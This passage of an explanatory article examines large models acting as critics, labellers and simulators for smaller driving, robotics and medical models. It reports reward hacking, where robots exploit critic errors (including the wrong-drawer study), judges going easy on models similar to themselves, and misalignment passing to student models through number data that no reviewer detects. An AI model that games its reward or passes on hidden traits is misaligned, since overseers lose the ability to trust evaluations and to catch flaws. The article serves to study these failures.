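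Fewer than 1% of the flags are real. The critic is still useful, because at two minutes per segment, people could review the flagged segments in about 340 hours, compared with 33,000 hours for the whole million. The review is essential, because if the developer retrained on every flagged segment, more than 99% of the corrections would change driving that was already fine. For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,500.

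A second critic with the same error rates would cut the false alarms to about 100 and keep 90 of the 95 real failures, if it made its mistakes independently of the first. If it made the same mistakes as the first, it would remove no false alarms.

The five misses are much harder to deal with. They are among nearly 990,000 unflagged segments, so reviewers would have to watch about 198,000 to expect to find one. This also makes the 95% figure hard to verify on real traffic. A developer can plant known failures in the logs and count how many the critic finds, but planted failures may be easier to recognise than natural ones. The misses matter most if they are situations that the driving model also misreads, since neither retraining nor the critic's evaluation would then correct them.

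### How far critics agree with people

General-purpose models did poorly as driving critics in tests from 2025 and early 2026. In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) showed models two possible paths through a scene and asked which was better. The researchers chose scenes that fixed rules tend to misjudge, such as a car briefly leaving its lane to pass a stopped vehicle. GPT-5 agreed with the human choice 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained for the task agreed 76% of the time.

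One annotator, the study's main author, made all the human choices, so the study could not measure how often two experts would agree. The trained critic also changed its verdict on about 18% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two paths. Its input is a single moment rather than a video, so it can make errors when, for example, a traffic light is changing.

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well critics judge whether a two-second clip of driving is reasonable. The measure was the chance that a critic scores a random reasonable clip above a random bad one (the AUC), which is 50% for guessing. GPT-5.4 reached 48.6% and Gemini 3.1 reached 56.6%, though newer general models may do better. A standard set of fixed rules reached 57.7%, and the researchers' own 8-billion-parameter critic reached 78.9%.

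That critic looks at the scene and selects which of seven rules apply, such as keeping to the lane or making progress. Ordinary code then does the geometry to check whether the car followed them. A 2-billion-parameter version of this design scored 78.0%, compared with 68.7% for a similarly trained model that gave scores directly. The difference is consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding that general models are imprecise about space. In one example, a model that scored directly missed a car leaving its lane during a left turn. Using code for the geometry also lets people read that part of the critic.

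Accuracy alone can make a useless critic look competent. At one threshold, GPT-5.4 classified 76.7% of the clips correctly, but 76.7% of the clips were reasonable, so a critic that approved every clip would have had the same accuracy.

Bad clips are also far more common in the test set, at 23.3%, than in a fleet. Suppose 59% of a critic's flags are right on that set, which is about the best critic's average. With the same error rates in a fleet where one segment in 10,000 is bad, only about one flag in 2,100 would be right. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since Sun and colleagues deliberately collected confusing clips and a critic should raise fewer false alarms on ordinary driving. Even so, a developer can't assume that a critic will be as precise in a fleet as on a benchmark.

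The meaning of a critic's accuracy score also depends on where the labels came from. Chen and colleagues report that their critic judged collisions correctly 80.6% of the time, against labels calculated from the vehicles' positions. It scored 97.6% on traffic-law violations, but those labels came from another vision-language model, Qwen3.5. The higher figure therefore measures agreement with Qwen3.5 and provides little evidence that Qwen3.5's labels were legally correct.

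### What happens when students train on a critic's scores

Students can improve a lot when a critic supplies their reward. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) compared two critics with a human judge in training a real robot arm, with 20 test trials per task. Chen and colleagues compared their critic with a rule-based score in simulated driving.

| Task | Before training | Off-the-shelf critic | Purpose-built critic | Human or rule-based reward |
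| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot moves a toy monkey | 5% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
| Robot opens a drawer | 10% | 45% | 80% | 90% |
| Driving score | 40.2 | Not tested | 51.4 | 55.0 |

The off-the-shelf critic was Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics. Lee and colleagues also tested 22 vision-language models on recorded robot attempts and found none reliable across all robots and scenes. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that critics can score the same attempt differently when someone rephrases the instruction.

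In Chen and colleagues' study, the driving score rose but the ride became much less comfortable. The comfort score fell from 42.9 to 19.2 with the critic's reward and to 14.8 with the rule-based reward. So training can make a student worse at whatever the score underweights, even when no large model is involved.

A learned critic adds errors of its own, and the model being trained can learn to exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the reward predicted by a vision-language critic rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, with a critic's score as the only feedback. Robots reached a 50% success rate on seven tasks with GPT-5 as critic, five with Gemini, and 24 with a purpose-built critic. The failures with the general-purpose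 critics were mostly due to reward hacking.

Schroeder and colleagues found that critics missed brief events, misjudged objects that were partly out of view, and gave credit when a task merely looked nearly finished. Reward hacking increased when they trained their critic only on expert demonstrations. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that their smaller critic's average error on a five-point scale rose from 0.85 to 1.45 without artificially created failures in the training data. This is a problem for driving because a good fleet records very little bad driving, so developers have to simulate or invent the other examples.

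*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a form of reward hacking that is much easier to overlook than a robot never finishing its task. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opened the upper one. Before training, it opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and failed by opening the wrong one in 14.1%. Training on a critic's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the reward was the simulator's record of the true outcome, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

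This critic would have passed two common checks. Success went up during training, and the critic separated successes from failures with an AUC of 85%. But most failures were easy to recognise because the attempt achieved almost nothing. The AUC was only 54% when separating successes from wrong-drawer failures.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. When training rewards a high score *r* but penalises departures from the original behaviour, the ideal outcome is:

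new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × exp(*r*/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. For small changes, a type of outcome therefore becomes more common whenever its average score is above the average of the attempts it competes with. The critic gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Both outcomes scored well above average, so both became more common, even though the critic scored successes slightly higher. If every attempt got exactly the average score for its type and β were 1, successes would rise from 17% to 23% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 18%.

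The effect carried over to a physical robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials after training on the critic's scores, compared with 8.3% before training and 10.0% after training on true outcomes.

A driving critic could make the same kind of mistake. A car that squeezes past a cyclist makes good progress and may score far above one that stays behind, so training could produce more close passes along with more good ones. Luo and colleagues test for this before training by running the untrained student, labelling the outcomes, and checking whether the dangerous type scores above the attempts it competes with. The test took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It gave the right answer in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction beforehand.

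They also found a fix that works in simulation. Before the critic scored an attempt, they returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position and redrew the images. The critic then gave no credit for moving the wrong drawer. Success rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9.

These results qualify Lee and colleagues' more encouraging finding that, in simulation, more accurate critics produced more successful robots, with a correlation of 0.83. Lee and colleagues measured success, which also rose in the drawer experiment. But wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.6 points when Luo and colleagues trained the drawer robot with Lee and colleagues' critic, so a safety developer needs to count harmful failures separately.

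### When the critic and the driver come from the same model

Waymo warns that without a discerning critic, the driver risks "grading its own homework". Yet Waymo's driver and critic come from one Foundation Model. NVIDIA similarly suggests that carmakers use Alpamayo 2 Super as a teacher, "an evaluation critic" and a source of training data, so that they don't have to maintain separate models. If the shared model mistakes smoke for mist, the student may learn to drive into it and the critic may approve. This is the most serious objection to the arrangement, because the critic is there to find such errors.

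The best measurements of shared errors come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of tests, compared with 33% for random choice. Two Meta models, one probably adapted from the other to handle images as well as text, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed. Waymo's situation is uncomfortably similar, although adding vision may have changed the model's language skills much less than Waymo's adaptations change a driving model.

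Buying the critic from another company may not help much. In Kim and colleagues' data, having the same developer raised models' agreement on errors by only two to seven percentage points, and more accurate models had more errors in common. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of judge made mistakes in the same places.

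Critics are also more lenient toward models similar to themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which language models marked each other's answers without an answer key. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, against 41% for the small Qwen model). Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher marks, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

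Their measure of similarity builds on one called error consistency, which a carmaker could apply to a driver and its critic:

*k* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong, and expected agreement is the rate for two models with independent errors. Suppose people label 1,000 difficult scenes, and the driver and the critic each misjudge 100 of them (invented numbers). If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 10 scenes and they agree in 82% of scenes. If both are wrong in 60 scenes, they agree in 92%, and *k* is 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56. The critic is 90% accurate in both cases, but it misses 60 of the driver's 100 mistakes in the second case, compared with 10 in the first.

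Waymo can reasonably reply that it adapts the driver and the critic separately, for different tasks, and that the critic reviews the drive with hindsight. If the car drives into smoke and then brakes sharply, the recording shows that something went wrong, even if neither model interpreted the smoke correctly. Hindsight helps less with a near miss that leaves no visible trace.

Waymo also has people examine the most complex cases and adds expert judgement before release. If those people mainly see what the Critic has flagged, they will rarely find the problems it missed. Complaints from riders and the public can reveal those problems, because they reach Waymo whether or not the Critic flagged anything.

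Crash data are independent in the same way. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) quotes Waymo's own peer-reviewed research, which found that over 127 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had a thirteenth as many crashes that injured pedestrians as human drivers have. Together with the low rate of serious-injury crashes, this is strong evidence that Waymo's process as a whole doesn't leave many dangerous errors undetected. But serious crashes are so rare that a new blind spot in the latest release would take a long time to show up in the data. A carmaker that builds its driver and critic from Alpamayo 2 Super has no such record yet.

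Two measurements would address the objection more directly. A developer could compare the critic's miss rate on its own driver's errors with its miss rate on similar errors by an unrelated driving model, using human labels for both. If the critic missed 5% of the unrelated model's errors and 30% of its own driver's, their shared origin would be the likely reason. The developer could also take every crash, near miss and complaint identified without the critic and count how many the critic had already flagged. Waymo's posts on its Critic include neither figure. Until a developer has both, it is safer to use the critic to choose what people review and to base the release decision mainly on tests that don't depend on it.

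## The large model as data generator

Developers often have too few real examples of rare situations to train or test a student on them. A large model can supply more examples by labeling recordings of real events, inventing new examples, or generating a simulated world in which the student acts. As the model makes up more of the data, the developer has less real data to check it against.

| Generated data | What goes in | What comes out | How an error reaches the student |
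| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels | Real images, reports or driving clips | A category or explanation for each one | The student learns a wrong answer about a real event |
| Invented examples | Instructions and a few real examples | New records, reports or images | The student learns the wrong frequencies and never sees what the generator leaves out |
| Simulated worlds | A map, a starting image and the student's actions | Sensor data, moment by moment | The student relies on things that are true only in the simulator |

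### Labelling medical images

Hospitals hold large archives of X-rays, each with a written report. To train a small image classifier on them, the reports must first be converted into labels such as "fracture: present", which is slow and expensive to do by hand. A large language model can extract the labels instead. The classifier then learns to predict them from the images alone, and the large model is not used to diagnose patients.

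Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, used GPT-4o to extract labels from the reports of about 6,900 X-ray examinations of clavicles, elbows and thumbs. GPT-4o marked each of 25 to 29 possible findings as present, absent or uncertain. A medical student, supervised by a senior radiologist, checked the test labels against the reports and found 98.6% of them correct. Because each report had so many labels, even this small error rate meant that GPT-4o got every label right in only 71% to 86% of reports, depending on the hospital and body part.

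As with critics, high overall accuracy can hide a particular weakness. GPT-4o's weakness was in recognizing when a report expressed doubt about a finding. In the test sets, 238 reports expressed doubt about at least one finding, and GPT-4o detected the doubt in 147 of them.

The students used ResNet50, a standard image network with about 25 million parameters. For elbows, their average AUC across findings was 80%, and 79% on images from a second hospital. Results varied widely between findings. On clavicle images, the AUC was 95% for fractures but 59% for swelling or bruising, which fell to 47% at the second hospital, no better than guessing. Swelling is hard to see on an X-ray and there were few examples, so label errors may not be the cause. The study didn't include a classifier trained on human labels, which would have shown how much the label errors lowered the AUC.

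*Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models* (Zhang, Vasudev and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to sort 2,097 chest X-ray examinations into diseased and not diseased, again from the reports alone. On a sample of 210 reports, GPT-4o agreed with a radiologist 92.9% of the time. It missed 12 of the 126 diseased cases and marked 3 of the 84 healthy ones as diseased. The best of four small networks trained on its labels reached an AUC of 83.2%, but the test labels appear to have come from GPT-4o too, so the AUC measures agreement with GPT-4o.

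How much label errors harm the student depends on whether they follow a pattern. If GPT-4o missed one fracture in ten at random, the student would still see nine correctly labelled fractures for each wrong one, and would mostly learn to recognise fractures. If GPT-4o missed the same number, but only fractures that a radiologist had called "possible", the student might learn that faint fractures are normal, even though the labels would be just as accurate overall. Labels taken from reports also repeat any mistakes the radiologist made, since GPT-4o was not given the images.

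Even with good labels, a small model may perform worse than its teacher. In *SHIELD* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the details in clinical notes that could identify a patient, and a 184-million-parameter student learned to find them. The student found 88% of them and did worse than Gemini in nearly every category. It found 67% of web addresses, but the test contained only 82, so the true rate could be from about 52% to 83%.

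### Labelling driving footage

Driving labels can be much more elaborate. NVIDIA offers Alpamayo 2 Super as an auto-labeller. It takes a clip from up to seven cameras and the path the car then took, and writes a structured explanation of the manoeuvre. It also draws boxes around the objects it mentions, so a reviewer or a program can check that they are there. NVIDIA says this can shorten labelling from months to days.

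On 8,000 clips, Alpamayo's explanations scored 0.652 for similarity to those of human experts, compared with 0.450 for Qwen3-VL, a general model of about the same size. Another NVIDIA model did the scoring. A score of 0.652 could mean that a third of the explanations name the wrong cause, or that nearly all are right but worded differently. NVIDIA reports the same two figures for a separate question-answering test, so one pair may be a mistake.

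Giving the model the car's later path helps it explain a manoeuvre, but can also lead to a plausible wrong answer. Suppose a driver braked for a child at the kerb. If the model misses the child but detects a distant traffic light, it may attribute the braking to the light. The explanation fits the path, but a student trained on it learns the wrong reason to brake. For clips without a recorded path, NVIDIA's example code has Alpamayo predict one and then explain it as if the car had driven it. A bad prediction therefore produces a label that justifies bad driving.

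### Invented examples

When there are no recordings to label, a developer can ask a large model to write new examples, usually by showing it a few real ones. A small set of real examples easily misses rare cases. If a condition affects one patient in 100, a random sample of 80 records has a 45% chance of containing no one with it.

The model also copies any imbalance in its examples. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) tested this with census, criminal-justice and medical datasets. The researchers gave language models between 20 and 100 example records and had them generate 5,000 new ones for each test. When the researchers altered some of the examples to disadvantage one group, the new records repeated the pattern, and classifiers trained on them treated that group worse on real test data. Overall performance stayed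 high, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the bias. Cleaning up the examples or adding instructions to the prompt reduced the bias but did not reliably remove it.

### Model collapse

Invented data can do more damage if developers use it to train the next generator. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that training each generation of a model only on the previous generation's output leads to what they called model collapse, in which rare cases disappear first and the output drifts from reality.

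When each new generator learns from the previous one's output, rare cases disappear first. For example, if a condition affects one patient in 10,000 and each generator learns from 10,000 records, there is a 37% chance that the first sample contains no patient with the condition. A generator that only reproduces what it has seen will then never produce one, and neither will later generators trained on its output.

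He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, found the same thing in medical text. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on real radiology reports, then repeatedly trained a fresh copy on the previous generation's output. By the fourth generation of synthetic training, the vocabulary had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200, and a sample of reports contained no mention of masses, nodules or fractures. Across the study, the rate of false reassurance, where a model misses a dangerous condition and reports nothing wrong, tripled to 40%. Mixing in real data and filtering for quality helped, but generating more synthetic data did not.

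This is an extreme case, because developers rarely throw away all their real data. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, worked out exactly when collapse happens in a simple setting, where a model repeatedly estimates the mean and spread of bell-shaped data. In round *t*, it adds *nₜ* new points to its pool, which then holds *Nₜ₊₁*. A fraction *αₜ* of the new points comes from the model itself and the rest from reality. The estimates converge to the truth if, and only if, this sum grows without limit:

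Σ (1 − *αₜ*) × *nₜ*/*Nₜ₊₁*

Each term is the share of newly added real data in the pool. Any fixed share of real data in each round is enough, even 1%, and the real points don't need to be labeled as real. But learning slows once more than half of each batch is generated. With batches of constant size, halving the average squared error of the mean requires about doubling the number of rounds when less than half of each batch is generated, and multiplying it by about 32 when 90% is.

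*Context Collapse* (2026), however, cites a proof that as little as 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This probably differs from Turgeman and Tirer's result because their generator improves along with its data, whereas a generator with a fixed flaw keeps adding the same error. A frozen teacher is more like the generator with a fixed flaw. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) adds that keeping all the old data prevents collapse but doesn't improve the model from round to round.

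The proportion and quality of the synthetic data both matter. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) tested mixtures with up to 50% synthetic data and describes the damage as modest at 20%, severe at 50%, and worse with more rounds or weaker quality control. Careful selection can help a good deal. In one experiment from *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), an image generator trained on 40,000 images selected from a pool of real and synthetic images did far better than one trained on 40,000 random images from the same pool. It also beat the original generator, which was trained on 32,768 real images, but the pool's 10,000 new real images may account for some of that gain.

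Training one student from one teacher is only one step of this process, so full collapse isn't the main worry. It becomes a risk if a company trains its next teacher on data from the previous teacher's simulator or on explanations the previous teacher generated. Waymo's fleet collects new real driving data every week, which is the best protection as long as the rare events in that data reach the training set.

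### Simulated worlds

To learn to drive, a student needs to see the results of its own actions. If it brakes in a replay of recorded traffic, the car behind carries on as if nothing had happened, which Waymo compares to stepping into a video. This is open-loop simulation. In closed-loop simulation, the world responds:

1. The driving model receives sensor data and chooses a path.
2. The simulator moves the car along it and updates the other road users, who may react.
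3. A renderer produces what the car's sensors would now detect.
4. The driving model receives this new data and chooses again.

Until recently, the most realistic renderers rebuilt a scene in 3D from a recorded drive. They work well near the recorded route, but objects blur or go missing when the simulated car strays from it. A generative simulator replaces the rebuilt scene with a model that has learned what the world looks like from a huge amount of video.

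NVIDIA's version, described in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), has 2 billion parameters and was trained on about 21,000 hours of driving. It starts with one camera image, a text description of conditions such as weather, and a schematic map with lane lines and a box for each road user. As the car moves, the simulator redraws the map, and OmniDreams generates the next fraction of a second of video from it, using its earlier frames to keep the scene consistent. A developer can turn day into night by changing the text, or add a vehicle by changing the map.

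Waymo (2026) announced a similar system in February, the Waymo World Model. It builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and generates lidar data as well as camera images. Because Genie 3 learned from a wide range of videos, Waymo can simulate things its fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. The Waymo World Model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. The simulators that Waymo runs at scale are distilled students, so they too may lose rare cases.

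A simulator can mislead a student about how things look or how they behave. If simulated drivers always give way to a merging car, a student trained by reinforcement learning will learn to push in more often because it works. This error is hard to spot because the simulated video may look perfect. Rendering errors are just as hard to spot if the student relies on an image detail that a person wouldn't notice.

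### Comparing simulated and real data

Engineers call the difference between a simulation and the real world the reality gap. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), it includes differences in sensor data, the behaviour of other road users, and the vehicle's dynamics and timing. Test engineers interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said a simulator good enough for testing a car's planning may be unsuitable for testing its perception, because shadows, reflections and sensor quirks are hard to reproduce.

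Fréchet video distance is a standard measure of the gap between the statistics of generated and real video, and lower scores are better. In NVIDIA's tests of OmniDreams, the score rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds of a 20-second simulated drive to 268.4 in the last five, so a student learns from less realistic images the longer a scene runs.

Another way to test generated images is to run ordinary detection software on them and check whether it finds the vehicles and lanes the map specified. NVIDIA did this for three versions of OmniDreams but didn't include real footage in the comparison. The results therefore show which version is best, but not how much harder generated images are for the software to read than real ones.

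The most useful measure for a developer is whether driving models perform the same in simulation as on the road. NVIDIA tested four models on 501 scenes and found that OmniDreams ranked them in the same order as NuRec, its 3D reconstruction system. NuRec is also a simulator, so this is only indirect evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful stand-in for the real world, though NVIDIA calls it direct. Three of the four models were versions of the same model with four, two or one cameras, and most simulators would probably rank those correctly. A safety case also needs accurate crash rates, which a correct ranking doesn't guarantee.

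*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared simulation with real driving and found that pure simulation underestimated how much real driving varies from run to run. Mixed reality, which adds virtual obstacles to data from real sensors, produced the most realistic images.

All these methods need real recordings for comparison, but generative simulators are most valuable for events that nobody has recorded. Waymo's announcement gives no measurement of the gap for any scene, and for the tornado scene there may be no real recording to compare with.

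### Checking data before training

An advantage of using a large model only in development is that people can check its output before it can do harm. They can read the generated data, count what is in it, compare it with other sources and correct it before anyone trains a small model on it. If the developer keeps a copy, engineers can also search it later for the examples that caused unwanted behavior in the small model. When a running model makes a wrong decision, the car or device acts on it before anyone can review it.

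*Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, 2026) shows an efficient way to check labels. GPT-5.4 relabelled 24,434 chest-scan reports that already had labels from another source. The two sets agreed on 96.4% of 439,812 labels, which left radiologists about 16,000 disagreements to settle. Errors that both sources made would remain, so it was sensible for radiologists to also label 100 random reports from scratch.

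For larger datasets, people can check only a small sample. Suppose one in 10,000 of Alpamayo 2 Super's 3.7 million training explanations contained a particular dangerous error. There would be 370 of them, but a random sample of 3,000 explanations would have only a 26% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, reviewers would need to read about 30,000, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each.

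Some errors can't be seen in any single example. *GreenRFM* (2026) reports that radiologists in China re-read 554 chest scans labelled positive for hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, and would have reported only 188 of them by local standards. The original labels weren't necessarily wrong, but a student trained on them would report the condition far too often in a Chinese hospital. Summary statistics can mislead too. When He and colleagues repeated their experiment with eye-clinic notes and a larger model, the vocabulary more than tripled. Much of the growth was irrelevant words, and the terms doctors use to distinguish types of glaucoma were disappearing, even though the larger vocabulary looked like healthy variety.

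Missing cases are the hardest to notice, because reviewers can only correct what is in the data. A developer can count how often each expected situation appears, but this won't reveal the absence of situations nobody thought of. Sometimes the labelling process removes cases. In Yamagishi's study, a cloud provider's content filter blocked 12 reports. If such a filter tends to block descriptions of violent injuries, the student model will be trained on fewer of them. Student models can also pick up traits from data in which no reader would find any sign of those traits.

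### Using one generator for training and testing

These problems become much worse if the same model also produces the test. Suppose a teacher mislabels 50 of 1,000 test scenes. The developer would then choose a student that copies every mistake and scores 100% over one that gets every scene right and scores 95%.

Errors in test labels can distort results in either direction. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) calculates the effect for a medical classifier. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and a language model labels all 1,000 as diseased, along with 900 (10%) of the healthy patients. A perfect classifier would detect only the 1,000 real cases, so it would appear to detect only 53% of the 1,900 labeled cases.

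A classifier that makes the same mistakes as the labeller looks better than it is. If 30% of patients are sick and the labeller is right 90% of the time, a classifier that is right for 80% of both sick and healthy patients can appear to be right for 91% of the sick and 89% of the healthy, by Chavoshi and colleagues' formula. Shared mistakes are the more dangerous case because a student trained on the labeller's output is especially likely to make them.

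Simulators have the same problem. If a student learns to force its way into traffic because simulated drivers always give way, a test in that simulator will show it merging smoothly. Waymo trains and tests its driver in a simulator that comes from the same Foundation Model as the driver. NVIDIA went further and turned its simulator, OmniDreams, into a driving model. That model had the fewest incidents in OmniDreams, but it also came first in NuRec, so its result doesn't depend on being tested in its own simulator. However, both tests used the same traffic and physics software, so they would share any errors in it.

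The safeguard is to measure final performance on real data that the generator did not choose or label. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) follows this rule for a set of small text classifiers, with a large model labelling the training data but not the test data. The developers also used the independent test to help choose a teacher, and found that even the best candidate was far from perfect.

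People should ideally label the test data without seeing the teacher's answers. In Kreutzer and colleagues' study, the medical student corrected GPT-4o's labels instead of labeling from scratch, and people who review a plausible answer tend to miss some errors. The test set also has to include enough rare cases to measure performance on them, and it must exclude patients or drives that appear in the training data.

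Developers can't fully follow the rule for events that nobody has recorded. They can stage some of these events on a closed course, add virtual obstacles to real sensor data, or run the test in a second simulator that shares as little as possible with the one used for training. If the student fails, they have found something to fix. A pass is much weaker evidence than a pass on real data, and developers should treat it that way in the safety case.

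## Biases and hidden traits that pass from teacher to student

A student can learn more from its teacher than its intended task. It may become weak on particular categories, absorb prejudices in the generated data, or acquire habits that no reader could find in the training examples. Developers can detect weak categories and prejudices by measuring results for each group. Hidden habits are much harder to detect, and researchers still disagree about when students acquire them.

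### Changes that averages hide

Distillation can leave a student's overall accuracy almost unchanged while moving its errors from one category to another. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, measured this in image classifiers. They trained each teacher and student design five times, along with versions of the small model trained without a teacher. They then compared accuracy in each category, allowing for differences in overall accuracy. Accuracy differed significantly in as many as 41% of categories.

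One test used ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. The teacher was 81.0% accurate, and the small model reached 78.7% without a teacher.

| Distillation temperature | Student's accuracy | Categories that differ from the small model without a teacher | Categories that differ from the teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 78.8% | 83 | 397 |
| 5 | 79.5% | 215 | 206 |

The statistical test would flag about 50 of the 1,000 categories by chance even if distillation changed nothing, so 83 flagged categories is a small effect and 397 is a large one. A difference can be an improvement or a loss. As the temperature rose, the student's strengths and weaknesses became more like the teacher's, which is good or bad depending on the teacher.

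Mohammadshahi and Ioannou also tested whether students treated groups of people equally, using face photographs and online posts. One of their measures is the equalised odds difference:

EOD = max(gap in detection rate, gap in false-alarm rate)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pedestrian detector finds 98% of adults and 93% of children, with false-alarm rates of 1% and 2%. The gaps are five points and one point, and the equalized odds difference (EOD) is the larger of the two, five points. In the experiments, students became fairer as the distillation temperature rose, and some became fairer than their teachers, but this did not hold at extreme temperatures of 20 to 40. None of the tests involved pedestrians or patients. Still, a setting that engineers usually choose for accuracy can change which people a model fails on, so a developer should measure errors by group again after distillation,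 even if the teacher has passed such a test.

### Bias in generated training data

When a large model writes the training data, its biases can pass to the student through the content. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) mixed real data with examples that a language model had written under instructions designed to produce various kinds of bias. The generated examples made up zero to 50% of the mix.

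In one task, the trained model identified people's professions from short biographies. Adding the biased examples made it more accurate on men's biographies and less accurate on women's, whatever the kind or amount of bias. The biased examples also raised the salaries the model recommended for both sexes, but usually by more for men. Repeating the cycle of generating examples and training on them made the bias worse, and eventually performance fell for the majority groups too.

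In a hiring task, the largest disparities came from instructions that didn't mention gender or ask for a balance of men and women. This is probably the most relevant result for developers, who are far more likely to forget to ask for balance than to ask for stereotypes.

But on tasks only loosely related to the bias, such as detecting hate speech, performance generally improved when 10 or 20% of the data was generated. A developer who checked only those tasks would conclude that the generated data was helping.

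Li and colleagues tried three remedies: marking generated text as possibly biased, masking words that refer to groups, and adding a term to the training loss that pulls generated text closer to real text. Each worked in only some settings. They mainly studied models trained on their own output, so the size of the effect may differ when a large model teaches a small one.

### The number-sequence experiment

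Li and colleagues' bias was at least present in the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a trait can pass through data that has no apparent connection with it. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The main experiment works like this:

1. Take a language model and instruct it to love owls. This is the teacher.
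2. Give the teacher short lists of numbers and ask it to continue them.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything other than numbers in the required format.
4. Take a fresh copy of the original model, without the instruction, and train it on the remaining numbers. This is the student.
5. Ask the student, in many different wordings, to name its favourite animal.

The student named owls much more often than the original model did. Cloud and colleagues also compared it with a second student, which they trained on numbers from a teacher that had been given no instruction. This comparison rules out the possibility that training on numbers from any teacher makes a model favor owls.

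The same thing happened with other animals, with trees, and with teachers that wrote computer code or worked through mathematics problems. It also happened with misalignment, meaning a general tendency to give harmful or hostile answers. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the students still became misaligned. In the mathematics version, they kept only correct, harmless reasoning and got the same result.

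Neither the researchers, who read many examples, nor the language models they used to classify others reliably detected traces of the traits in the data. This is a serious problem for teacher-only use, whose main safeguard is checking the data before training.

### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of the effect. If a teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the inputs are.

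A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Let *d* be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On some unrelated input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* records how much each output changes when each weight changes. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by:

*s* = η *J*ᵀ*Jd*

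Here η is the learning rate, the size of the step. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

*d* · *s* = η |*Jd*|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher.

A model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this movement can pass a trait from teacher to student. Suppose the teacher and student both start with their weights at zero. The sum *a* + *b* determines how each model continues number sequences, and *a* alone determines how much it likes owls. Someone then raises the teacher's *a* to 1, so its sum becomes 1. A student that learns only to match this sum will raise both weights equally, because both contribute equally, and will end with each at 0.5. It now matches the teacher's numbers exactly and has half of the teacher's liking for owls. If a different model stored its liking for owls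 in a third weight, training on the numbers would not change that weight.

The theorem covers a single small step. It doesn't show how strong a trait will become over a full course of training, or that the student will acquire every trait the teacher has.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed explanation for language models. An instruction to love cats shifts a model's internal activity roughly in one direction, known as a steering vector. When Blank and colleagues added this vector to a model without the instruction, students trained on the numbers it generated picked up the preference. When they kept the instruction but removed the vector, students picked up almost none of it. Students that picked up the preference had learned a closely matching vector of their own. Steering vectors also help predict which traits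 will transfer, since students failed to learn animal preferences that no steering vector could produce in the original model.

### How far the effect reaches

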